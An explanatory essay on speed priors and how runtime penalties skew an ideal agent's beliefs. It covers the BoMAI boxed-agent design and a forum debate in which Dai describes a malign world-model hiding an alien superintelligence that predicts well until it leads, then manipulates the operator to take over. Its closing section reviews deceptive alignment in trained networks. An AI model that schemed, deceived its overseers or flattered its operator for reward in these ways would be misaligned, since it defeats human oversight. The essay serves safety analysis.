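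The first bit of B's result refutes A, but the agent need not conclude that a search took place. A third program could behave like A and contain the result. It would be about 100 bits longer than B but 2^40 times faster, so B would lead it by 60 bits. If the result were only 10 bits long, the third program would lead B by 30 bits, and the agent would still deny the search. The agent can therefore come to believe in a search only if the result takes more bits to write down than the search loses to running time.

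Once the agent has accepted one such search, the next is easy to accept. A second search of 2^60 steps doubles the total to 2^61, which adds one bit to the penalty. The third adds 0.58 bits, and the second through the thousandth together add about 10 bits. But a search of 2^100 steps straight after the first would again add about 40 bits.

Under the geometric penalty, with β at 0.999999, the first search incurs a penalty of about 1.7 trillion bits, so its result would have to fill some 200 gigabytes to convince the agent. A second search in the same episode adds another 1.7 trillion bits. A second search in a later episode adds nothing, because the agent has by then accepted a program with a large enough allowance for every episode.

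### What a program can leave out

B's search eventually shows up in the data, but a lot of computation never does. Suppose the full program for a world takes T steps, and a faster program prints the same observations while skipping S of them. The faster program saves

log2(T / (T − S))

bits. To save k bits, it has to skip all but one part in 2^k of the work. It also needs instructions about what to skip and what to print instead, and it overtakes the full program only if these take fewer bits than it saves. The table gives the savings under S_Kt. Under S_Fast, only half as many bits of instructions are worth adding.

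| What the faster program leaves out | Bits it saves |
|---|---|
| One person's inner life, in a universe of 10^120 steps | less than 10^(−95) |
| Everyone the agent never meets, in a world of eight billion minds alone, if it meets 10,000 people | about 20 |
| Space that the agent cannot see, if the whole is 1,000 times as wide as the visible part | about 30 |
| Everything outside the solar system, in a universe of 10^120 steps | about 72 |
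| A 500-qubit computation of a million operations, in a universe of 10^120 steps | about 121 |

Light from some regions of space has not had time to reach the agent, and a program can avoid computing those regions by working backwards. To find the state of one place, it finds the states of the neighbouring places a moment earlier, then those of their neighbours, and so on to the beginning, storing each answer so that it never repeats the work. It never reaches regions that could not have influenced the agent. This rule is fairly short, so 30 bits may be enough to specify it, depending on the machine. The agent would then believe that nothing exists in those regions, and no telescope could correct that belief.

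Leaving out the visible stars is harder. The 72-bit figure comes from applying Lloyd's limit on operations per second to the sun's mass over 4.6 billion years. Those 72 bits are about nine characters of text, in which the program would have to specify how to produce starlight, cosmic rays and gravitational waves without their sources. It could instead compute distant galaxies in less detail, but nobody knows how short an instruction could do that and still match everything a telescope might show.

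The penalty often makes no difference to what the agent believes about the unrecorded past. If a coin landed 3,000 years ago and left no trace, both outcomes take equally long to compute, and the agent rightly stays at 50%. But if a laboratory runs a 500-qubit computation and erases the result before anyone reads it, and the instruction to skip that computation takes 50 bits, the agent is practically certain that it never took place. Because the result is gone, nothing will change the agent's mind. The agent would think otherwise if it had already accepted that an earlier run of the same size took place, because the erased run would then add at most one bit to the penalty.

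### Other people's minds

When you talk to a friend, the program that prints your observations might compute everything that goes on in her head, or only what she says and does in front of you.

In a universe of 10^120 steps, the second option barely lowers the penalty. Her neurons obey the same laws as everything else, so the program computes them unless it contains an exception. Singling her out takes far more bits than it saves, as it does in a universe that leaves one person out altogether, and here the program must also produce her words and gestures some other way. An exception for all brains would not have to single anyone out, but it would need a definition of a brain and a way to imitate everybody, and it would still save practically nothing. An agent with S_Kt in such a universe therefore has practically as much reason as an agent with M to believe that its friends think.

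The exception is more likely to lower the total penalty in a world that consists only of minds. The instruction to compute only the people the agent meets may well take fewer than 20 bits, in which case the agent will doubt that the others exist. It has less reason to doubt that the people it meets have real minds. An imitation that takes a thousandth as many steps as a real mind reduces the runtime penalty by 10 bits, so its description can be at most 10 bits longer, and writing out even a short text message takes more than that. If the imitation is shorter as well as faster, M also gives it more weight, so the agent's error doesn't come from the runtime penalty.

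Under the geometric penalty, an imitation can take far more bits and still be favoured over computing the person. A video of a person, at ten million bits per second for eighty years, takes about 2.5 × 10^16 bits, which is less than 1% of the penalty for computing one life when β is 0.999999. If all eighty years fell within one episode, the agent would become practically certain that the program contained only a recording of its friend.

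### An encrypted mind

A mind can also run in full without anyone being able to find it. Schneier explains in *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* that any computation can be reduced to additions and multiplications, and that IBM researcher Craig Gentry found a secure way to do both on encrypted data. A computer can therefore run any program on data it cannot read, and only someone with the key can read the result.

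jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, applies this to minds, following a thought experiment of Aaronson's. (The name is the pseudonym of Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) She assumes that a computer running a brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a brain, can be conscious. Suppose a company wants such emulations to work for it without experiencing the work, so it encrypts them and decrypts only what they produce. They might be writing papers about consciousness, and she finds it dubious that nobody was conscious while writing them. Moving the key a centimetre further away should make no difference, so neither should moving it a light year away in small steps. She thinks that destroying it there should make no difference either, and concludes that an encrypted mind is probably conscious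 even if no key exists anywhere.

If so, and if the encryption is as strong as cryptographers hope, someone who knew the complete present state of the universe could not feasibly work out what this mind believes, even with a quantum computer. Either nothing in reality efficiently produces the facts about what the mind believes, or reality has more computing power than physics, or reality contains information that physics leaves out. She finds the first option the least satisfying.

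In the comments under *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, a reader asks why efficiency should matter, and the author answers "Speed prior type reasons". A speed prior suggests that whatever process produces a person's experiences is reasonably efficient. When people see the result of a hard computation, such as a mined bitcoin, they assume that the computation happened somewhere. She thinks an experience that is hard to compute raises the same question of where the computation happened.

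Another commenter asks whether her speed prior predicts that we will never build a quantum computer so large that simulating it takes more than 99% of the work of simulating us. She says no, but adds that it is complicated. Under S_Kt, a machine that just reaches 99% multiplies the total running time by 100, a penalty of about 6.6 bits, and each further qubit adds about one more. According to *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?*, an observer who penalises running time should therefore strongly favour the hypothesis that he is a confused inhabitant of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules, who thinks he might live in a quantum world.

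She refers the commenter to an earlier essay, presumably her *A computational complexity argument for many worlds* from 2024. That essay uses a different rule, favouring worlds with many observers per step of computation. An ordinary computer needs an enormous number of steps to simulate a universe with large quantum computers, so there are very few observers per step if only one branch contains them, say 10^15 in total, but a reasonable number if every branch does. She therefore favours many worlds, though she admits that the rule is contentious. The physicist David Deutsch had already argued for many worlds from the difficulty of simulating quantum computers, and Aaronson, in *My talk at Columbia University*, leaves open whether that difficulty supports them.

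This rule reverses the penalty's effect on unseen minds. A world of eight billion minds contains eight billion times as many observers as a world of one, which cancels its 33-bit penalty. Observers in other branches make a quantum world more probable under this rule, although nobody will ever meet them. Under S_Kt they do not raise its probability, because S_Kt counts only the steps needed to print one agent's observations.

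For the same reason, an outside agent using S_Kt has no particular reason to doubt that the encrypted emulation is running. The agent never sees the mind decrypted, so the program for its world doesn't have to decrypt anything. Encryption does slow the emulation. *Secure homes for digital people* estimates that obfuscation, a related technique that hides the program itself, slows a computation by a factor of about 10^10, and suggests that homomorphic encryption could be much faster. Even a factor of 10^10 adds only 33 bits to the discount for a mind that runs alone, and practically nothing for one in a large universe.

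The discount becomes large if, like jessicata, one also requires some process to produce the mind's experiences in readable form. Suppose the key has 500 bits and nobody can do better than try every key. In a universe of 10^120 steps, the search adds at least 101 bits. A program that computes the whole of history could instead save the key when somebody generates it, and would then need only a description of where to look. Jessicata considers this, but doubts that a mind's present beliefs can depend on events in the distant past that no longer make any difference.

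The encrypted mind would probably make a mistake it could never discover. If it reasoned with S_Kt, it would look for the program with the lowest combined penalty that prints its experiences. A program that runs the mind and its surroundings without encryption is shorter and faster than one that encrypts them and then has to recover the key, so the mind would wrongly conclude that nobody had encrypted it.

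A commenter objects that the same reasoning would apply to a rainbow. The air and light completely determine how it looks to an observer, even if nobody else can work that out efficiently, yet we don't conclude that rainbows go beyond physics. She replies that nothing suggests rainbows are hard to compute as encryption is, and that if they were, they would raise the same problem. The commenter still seems right to separate the difficulty of decoding a mind from the difficulty of running it. Decoding takes the decoder's time, and the computer running the mind does its work whether or not anyone decodes it. Others reject the starting point. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) also argues from homomorphic encryption, but concludes that no algorithm can generate a particular human being's experiences, which would mean that the company's computers contain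 no such experiences.

### Whether a hidden mistake is a mistake

One can reply that none of these beliefs is an error. If two hypotheses agree about every observation anyone will ever make, perhaps there is no fact about which is true. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson makes the milder complaint that the simulation hypothesis is unfalsifiable and explains nothing.

The physicist Markus Müller has developed this attitude into a theory. His *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) replaces the question of what the world is like with the question of what you should expect to experience next. In his simplest model, an observer at any moment is just a string of bits, and M, after rescaling, gives the probability of the next bit. M is then a law of nature as well as a method of guessing.

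The model predicts that there will often seem to be an external world, though it doesn't assume one. Let μ be any computable process, and K(μ) the length of its shortest program. Müller proves that with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the chances of the observer's next bit approach those that μ gives. The observer can then pretend to live in the world that μ describes, and simpler worlds are more likely. Müller calls the computations behind such worlds convenient fictions. He considers it meaningless to say either that you live in base reality or that you live in a perfect simulation of it. If he is right, an agent that denies the erased quantum computation has not overlooked anything real.

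Under this theory, though, the 40-bit discount on B's result is still an error. M, which ignores running time, determines the objective chance of the next observation. If A and B are the only programs left, the chance of B's result is 50%, and an agent that puts it at one in a trillion is badly wrong. Müller allows for other methods of induction, so one could try replacing M with a speed prior, and slow searches would then really be that improbable. But he counts only predictions that hold for every universal machine, and speed priors depend on the machine much more than M does.

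Müller doesn't dismiss other minds either. Your world determines the probabilities of what your friend Bob's brain will do next, and the law determines the probabilities of what Bob will experience. Müller proves for his model that the two sets of probabilities agree ever more closely as Bob takes in more data, so you and Bob share a world. But they can also differ. Suppose you run a simulation and place a giant pink rabbit next to an inhabitant's house. You will see her react with surprise, but according to the theory, the woman you had been watching will probably continue in a world without the rabbit.

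On this account, Bob's mental state must be somewhere in your world. A program that computes his neurons contains it, but a program that computes only his behaviour may not. Both predict the same observations for you, and Müller says induction cannot tell such worlds apart. The theory therefore seems to leave open whether the Bob you meet has a mind that goes with his behaviour, even though all possible minds exist in a mathematical sense under the theory.

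Müller also draws practical conclusions from claims that no outsider can check. He argues that shutting down an isolated simulation does not end its inhabitants' experiences, and he questions the assumption that colonising the galaxy would create lives that would not otherwise exist. Someone who agreed might switch off a simulation that others would pay to keep running, and would not expect to observe any difference afterwards.

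A belief with no observable consequences can still affect what an agent does. This makes no difference to an agent that wants only a high reward signal, since the signal is one of its observations. But suppose an agent with S_Kt wants to prevent suffering, and lives in the world of eight billion minds, of whom it meets 10,000. If the instruction to leave out the rest takes 10 bits, the agent will put the odds at about 780 to 1 that the others don't exist, and will help one person it can see rather than 700 it can't. Or suppose the company with the encrypted emulations asks for the agent's approval. If the agent counts the time needed to find a 500-bit key, it will think suffering among the emulations is about 2^101 times less likely, and will approve the scheme to save a few dollars. The emulations couldn't tell the agent if they were suffering, because the company decrypts only their work.

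## Blind spot or protection in an AI system?

An agent that only maximises reward loses nothing by being wrong about hidden minds. BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which Cohen and colleagues designed in 2019, is one such agent. They gave it a geometric penalty so that it would disbelieve certain slow models of the world. Dai replied that the same penalty might make it trust something worse.

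### The agent in the sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining rewards are 0. BoMAI therefore can't increase its reward for the episode by affecting the outside world, so it gains nothing by taking control of it. Cohen and colleagues sketch such a room as a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a vacuum in each gap and explosives that destroy everything if air gets in.

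At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the hypothesis with the most weight, called its world-model, and plans as if it were true. In some episodes a human explorer chooses the actions instead, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from her. BoMAI provably eventually collects at least as much reward as the explorer would.

BoMAI has to learn where its reward comes from. Two world-models could both have predicted every reward correctly so far. The benign model simulates the world until the operator enters a reward, and outputs that reward. The memory-based model simulates a further year and outputs the number in the computer's memory at that point. The two agree as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But an agent that plans with the memory-based model has a reason to create an accomplice outside, who would gain power and rewrite the memory before the year is over. While BoMAI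 behaves well, its observations can't distinguish the two models, so which one it believes depends on its prior.

Cohen and colleagues settle it by making the memory-based model slow. After each episode, with a fixed probability, the operator has to take a drug before leaving. The drug makes him forget what happened. What he remembers affects the following year, and the memory-based model has to simulate that year before its input shows whether he took the drug. Whenever the simulation assumed the wrong answer, some of the computation is wasted.

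Suppose the operator takes the drug half the time and each wrong guess wastes a billion steps. The memory-based model then needs on average at least 500 million more steps per episode than the fastest benign model. With β at 0.999999, this reduces its weight by about 721 bits, so the benign model has more weight unless the memory-based model is more than about 721 bits simpler.

A 1/t rule would give much less protection. If the benign model takes 10^15 steps per episode, the same waste adds less than a millionth of a bit to the memory-based model's penalty. Even if episodes last an hour and every wrong guess makes the model simulate a whole year again, its running time increases by a factor of about 4,400, which adds only 12 bits.

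The main theorem is that if β is small enough (a smaller β is a harsher penalty), then with probability 1 there is some episode after which BoMAI always plans with a benign model. It rests on several assumptions, including that the true world is among BoMAI's hypotheses and that wrong guesses about the drug waste computation. The theorem doesn't specify how small β has to be or how long it will take to reach that episode. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) still contains only informal claims about BoMAI's behaviour before that episode. The argument is that BoMAI will quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

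The version published in 2020 penalises memory instead of time and also omits the drug. Its safety argument assumes that a world-model needs more memory during an episode to track the outside world as well as the room, and Cohen says the team tested this assumption empirically. The dispute with Dai concerns the earlier version, but it matters for any agent whose prior penalises running time.

### A schemer inside the hypothesis

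Cohen offered prizes for good criticism when he announced BoMAI on an online forum in 2019. Dai asked whether BoMAI's reference machine had to be a quantum computer, since the real world is quantum. Cohen replied that an ordinary machine would need more steps, but the number per episode would still be limited, so the theorem would hold. Dai pointed out that the number might be exponentially larger. Cohen agreed that this was bad in practice, though it didn't affect the proof.

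Dai worried that if exact physics takes exponential time, the true world-model would start with so little weight that the operator could never type enough text to bring it into the lead. Some faster model would lead instead, and it would have to predict the operator well. Dai suggested that this model might be a program containing an alien superintelligence, which runs efficiently on an ordinary computer and works out how to predict the operator. The alien would predict accurately until it had the lead, then make BoMAI print a text that manipulates the operator, and through him take over our universe.

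The alien can make BoMAI print a particular text just by predicting a high reward for it, because BoMAI relies on the leading model's predictions of how much reward each possible text would bring.

Cohen replied that such a model would lose to a simpler one. Let A be the algorithm the alien uses to predict the operator, and let B be the program in which the alien decides to use A, runs it, and watches for the right moment to betray BoMAI. B is slower because it does everything A does and more.

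Dai answered that B might be shorter. A good algorithm for predicting a human being may take many bits to write out, while an intelligence that has a reason to invent one may take few bits to specify. He compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets it to another star is probably a general intelligence with a goal that requires the journey, since a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be much longer.

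Under the geometric penalty, B leads A if

|A| − |B| > (extra steps per episode) × log2(1/β)

With β at 0.999999, a B that is 1,000 bits shorter leads as long as it wastes fewer than about 690 million steps per episode. A harsher penalty would prevent this, but would also reduce the true world's prior weight even further. Suppose exact physics takes 2^400 steps per episode, and the designer wants the true world to lose only a million bits. The penalty per step can then be at most about 4 × 10^(−115) bits, and B could waste 10^100 steps without losing a trillionth of a bit. A penalty mild enough for the true world to remain plausible is therefore too mild to rule out B, and only the lengths of the programs matter.

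Cohen's other reply was that, with a safe β, BoMAI would at worst be useless rather than dangerous. This is right, but it assumes the designer knows which values are safe. Dai agreed that with an extremely small β the leading model would only copy random bits to its output. As β increases, BoMAI gets smarter and may at some point become unsafe. Dai knew of no argument that BoMAI becomes useful before it becomes unsafe, and nobody can safely find the boundary by trial and error. Cohen suggested keeping β strict and excluding all models that use fewer than a certain number of steps, then gradually raising that number until BoMAI performs at a human level. He thought small increases would be safe if a scheming model always takes at least a fixed multiple of its harmless counterpart's time, but he had not worked this out in detail.

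### Christiano's contributions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained how the theorem and Dai's alien scenario could both hold. Every time the aliens make BoMAI do something strange, their model mispredicts and loses weight, so they can cause trouble only finitely often. The theorem allows any finite number of such episodes and assumes that people survive them. Dai replied that a single episode might be a disaster.

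Christiano also doubted that the aliens would be slow. Cohen was 97% confident that beings inside a simulated world would run an algorithm at least twice as slowly as a machine built for it, and 75% confident that evolved life would cause an egregious slowdown. Christiano objected that the program could hand control of the computer to the aliens, who would then run their code at full speed. Dai noted that some machines don't allow this. Christiano agreed, but thought that a machine for a speed prior should be able to run any program without much slowdown. The question hardly matters under a 1/t rule, because the penalty is one bit for a twofold slowdown and only ten bits for a thousandfold slowdown.

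Christiano then explained why the aliens might have the shorter program. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to write down, and a fast approximation that predicts people well takes 100,000. A program that contains the approximation needs all 100,000 bits, while one that contains a capable scientist needs the 1,000 bits plus a description of the scientist, who can derive the approximation by reasoning. Cohen replied that a program that only does science must be shorter than one that does science and then turns on its user. Christiano asked for an example of a good search procedure that would beat every program containing an agent with goals. Cohen thought powerful search heuristics tend to have short descriptions, but had no specific algorithm in mind. They did not settle whether a very good reasoner can be described in fewer bits than one with aims of its own.

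Christiano also found a flaw in Cohen's first prior, which penalised the length of a world-model's shortest description but not the time needed to unpack it. Suppose exact physics takes 10^15 steps per episode and β is 0.999, so that the true model is penalised by more than a trillion bits. A rival model could compute its predictions for the first N episodes in advance and store them in a table, which would avoid most of the penalty and make its description only a few bits longer. The true model could not overtake such rivals until the number of episodes was too large for any program shorter than about a trillion bits to print. Cohen conceded the point and put the chance that schemers would dominate that version at about one in five. In the revised design, he measured simplicity by the number of states in the Turing machine. He awarded Christiano $90 for this criticism and Dai $120 for the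 one about aliens with short descriptions.

Rohin Shah proposed a schemer that saves time by simulating only the actions it wants BoMAI to take and instantly predicting zero reward for the others. Cohen answered that the penalty counts only the computation for actions BoMAI takes. To choose those actions for their effects outside the room, the schemer would have to simulate these effects, which would make it one of the memory-based models that the theorem excludes. Shah accepted this argument.

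Dai's objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it removes most of the reason to expect protection during any realistic lifetime. Christiano thought the only good arguments for safety applied in the limit where the prior depends on running time and not at all on simplicity, and that harder physics would require an even harsher penalty. Even then, BoMAI would be safe only in the sense that it would have no goals outside the room. It might still flatter or manipulate the operator for reward, and Dai thought there was more than a 90% chance that this would be its best strategy if episodes and answers were long enough.

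### Adversaries that compute before they act

BoMAI has no stake in the outside world, but an AI system that guards a bank or runs a power grid does. Suppose such a system uses S_Kt, and an attacker spends months searching for a weakness. The attacker looks harmless until the search is over, like the program that finishes a long search before printing the result.

If the search takes 10^27 steps and the rest of the world takes 2^60, S_Kt makes the search about a billion times less probable, so the system would hardly prepare for it. With β at 0.999999, the geometric penalty would reduce the search's probability by about 10^21 bits if the search fell within one episode.

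The best counterargument is that the system probably already believes in a slow world. In a universe of 10^120 steps, the same search adds less than 10^(−92) of a bit to the penalty. Even in the smaller world, once the system accepts that one such search has happened, another adds at most one bit. The 1/t rule therefore makes the system underrate only an adversary who computes far more than everything else in its world combined. Someone with a large quantum computer could be such an adversary, since directly simulating a million operations on 500 qubits takes about 2^520 steps, which adds about 121 bits even in the large universe. The system might then keep trusting a code that the quantum computer can break.

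The system would learn from the attack, and the loss bounds limit how many such surprises it can have. But Filan and colleagues' theorem assumes that the loss from any single mistake is at most a fixed amount. Limiting the number of surprises doesn't help if the first successful attack destroys the bank.

### Leaks and luck

After a break-in, the system has to explain how the intruder got the password. It may prefer a leak to a computation, as it did with the laboratory that factored a number. It may even prefer a lucky guess. A password of eight random lower-case letters contains about 38 bits, so the first guess is correct with probability 2^(−38). If finding the password by computation takes 2^50 times as many steps as the rest of the world, S_Kt penalises that explanation by 50 bits. Other things being equal, the system considers a lucky guess about 4,000 times more likely than a computation.

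A second break-in with a new password changes this. The prior penalises two lucky guesses by 75 bits but two computations of the same size by only 51, because the second computation just doubles the running time. The system therefore soon stops attributing the break-ins to luck. It may still suspect a leak, since one dishonest employee could pass on every new password. If the intruder really has a powerful computer, the system may keep accusing innocent staff and changing passwords when it should be replacing the cipher.

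The runtime penalty is often reasonable. Stolen passwords have usually been leaked, and an investigator who starts by suspecting a secret supercomputer will waste a lot of time. The penalty is harmful only when it overrides good evidence that someone has that much computing power. A correct solution to a puzzle whose answer nobody knew would be such evidence, because a leak couldn't explain it, but a system that is almost certain of a leak has little reason to set the puzzle.

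### Long futures

Without rescaling, an agent with S_Kt expects a short future. How much this matters depends on where the leading program starts. If that program has to compute 13.8 billion years of history at a steady rate, the agent puts the chance that the world ends in the next thousand years at about 1 in 14 million, which a system that plans nuclear waste storage can ignore. If the program instead starts when somebody switches the system on, and takes the same time for each observation, then after one year the system gives the world an even chance of lasting another year and a 1% chance of lasting to year 100. It would see much less point in building a store that lasts for centuries.

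Even this system need not neglect the far future entirely. Each doubling of the world's age is half as likely as the one before but contains twice as many years. If the system values all years equally, every doubling adds the same amount to the total expected value. A designer can also remove the forecast by rescaling, and a longer future incurs no penalty under BoMAI's per-episode allowance.

Rescaling does not remove the bias against futures that contain a lot of computation. Suppose a system's leading program takes 10^60 steps, and humanity may either stay as it is or build a civilisation whose activities take 10^70 steps to compute. If the system will observe the results and no shortcut reproduces them, S_Kt makes the second future about 33 bits less probable. The system would put almost no effort into bringing about such a civilisation, or into preventing a terrible one. This bias also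 disappears in a universe that takes 10^120 steps to compute, as long as the program computes all matter in full detail anyway.

### Other minds

Under S_Kt, an agent in a large universe doesn't seriously doubt that other people have minds. The geometric penalty is the main threat to that belief, because it can lead a system to trust a model that contains only a recording of a person. If a designer tells that system to prevent suffering, the goal has nothing to apply to in the system's model of that person, because a recording doesn't suffer.

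The designer could use a fast model to predict what people do and a separate prior, without a runtime penalty, to judge whether they have minds. This seems the best answer, but it gives up some of the penalty's protection. If Dai is right about short programs that contain schemers, one of those programs might get the most weight under the second prior and influence the system's judgments about who matters.

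The geometric penalty excludes Dai's alien by lowering a hypothesis's prior by the same factor for every step of computation, including the steps that simulate the alien's thinking in a false hypothesis. It applies equally to the steps that simulate a neighbour's thinking in a true one. Under a 1/t rule, simulating either lowers the prior only slightly if the world is already slow to compute.

### Trained networks

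Today's AI systems are neural networks, which developers adjust until they perform well, without writing in an explicit prior over worlds. Several forum posts nevertheless propose training with a speed prior to guard against deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other goals later. *Deception I ain't got time for that* gives the basic argument that a deceptive program has to spend computation on planning its deception, so training that favours fast programs may select against it. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews such proposals and adds speculative ones for detecting deception while a network runs.

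*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* distinguishes two ways deception might arise. In the first, a network may acquire a bad goal early in training and then protect it from change. In the second, strong pressure towards simplicity may favour a network with the simplest possible goal, which survives only because the network hides it. The post argues that a well-tuned speed prior can largely prevent the second.

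*Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of an argument by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is less hopeful. It agrees that deceptive networks are slower than honest ones, but argues that they are also simpler, and that networks biased towards less computation would not perform well enough to compete. The form of the penalty also matters. If deception adds 10% to a network's computation, a 1/t rule reduces its weight by only 0.14 bits, which a tiny advantage in simplicity would outweigh. A penalty for every step could outweigh a much larger advantage, but would also penalise useful computation.

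These proposals penalise the network's own computation, whereas an ideal agent's speed prior penalises the computation a hypothesis attributes to the world. A network can represent the claim that a laboratory ran a sieve for three days without running the sieve, so training it to think quickly gives it no obvious reason to doubt the claim. If it can't predict a slow process's next result, it may, like a reasoner limited to k steps, treat the results as random while still believing the process exists.

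So far, the four blind spots are worries about idealised agents. To extend them to trained networks, someone would have to show that a network prefers explanations in which its surroundings do less computing, even when the evidence supports the alternatives equally well. One could test this by giving the network pairs of stories in which the same answer comes from either a leak or a long calculation, and varying only the length of the calculation. Computing would have to be equally cheap in every story, because long calculations normally cost money, which gives a sensible reader good reason to find them less likely.
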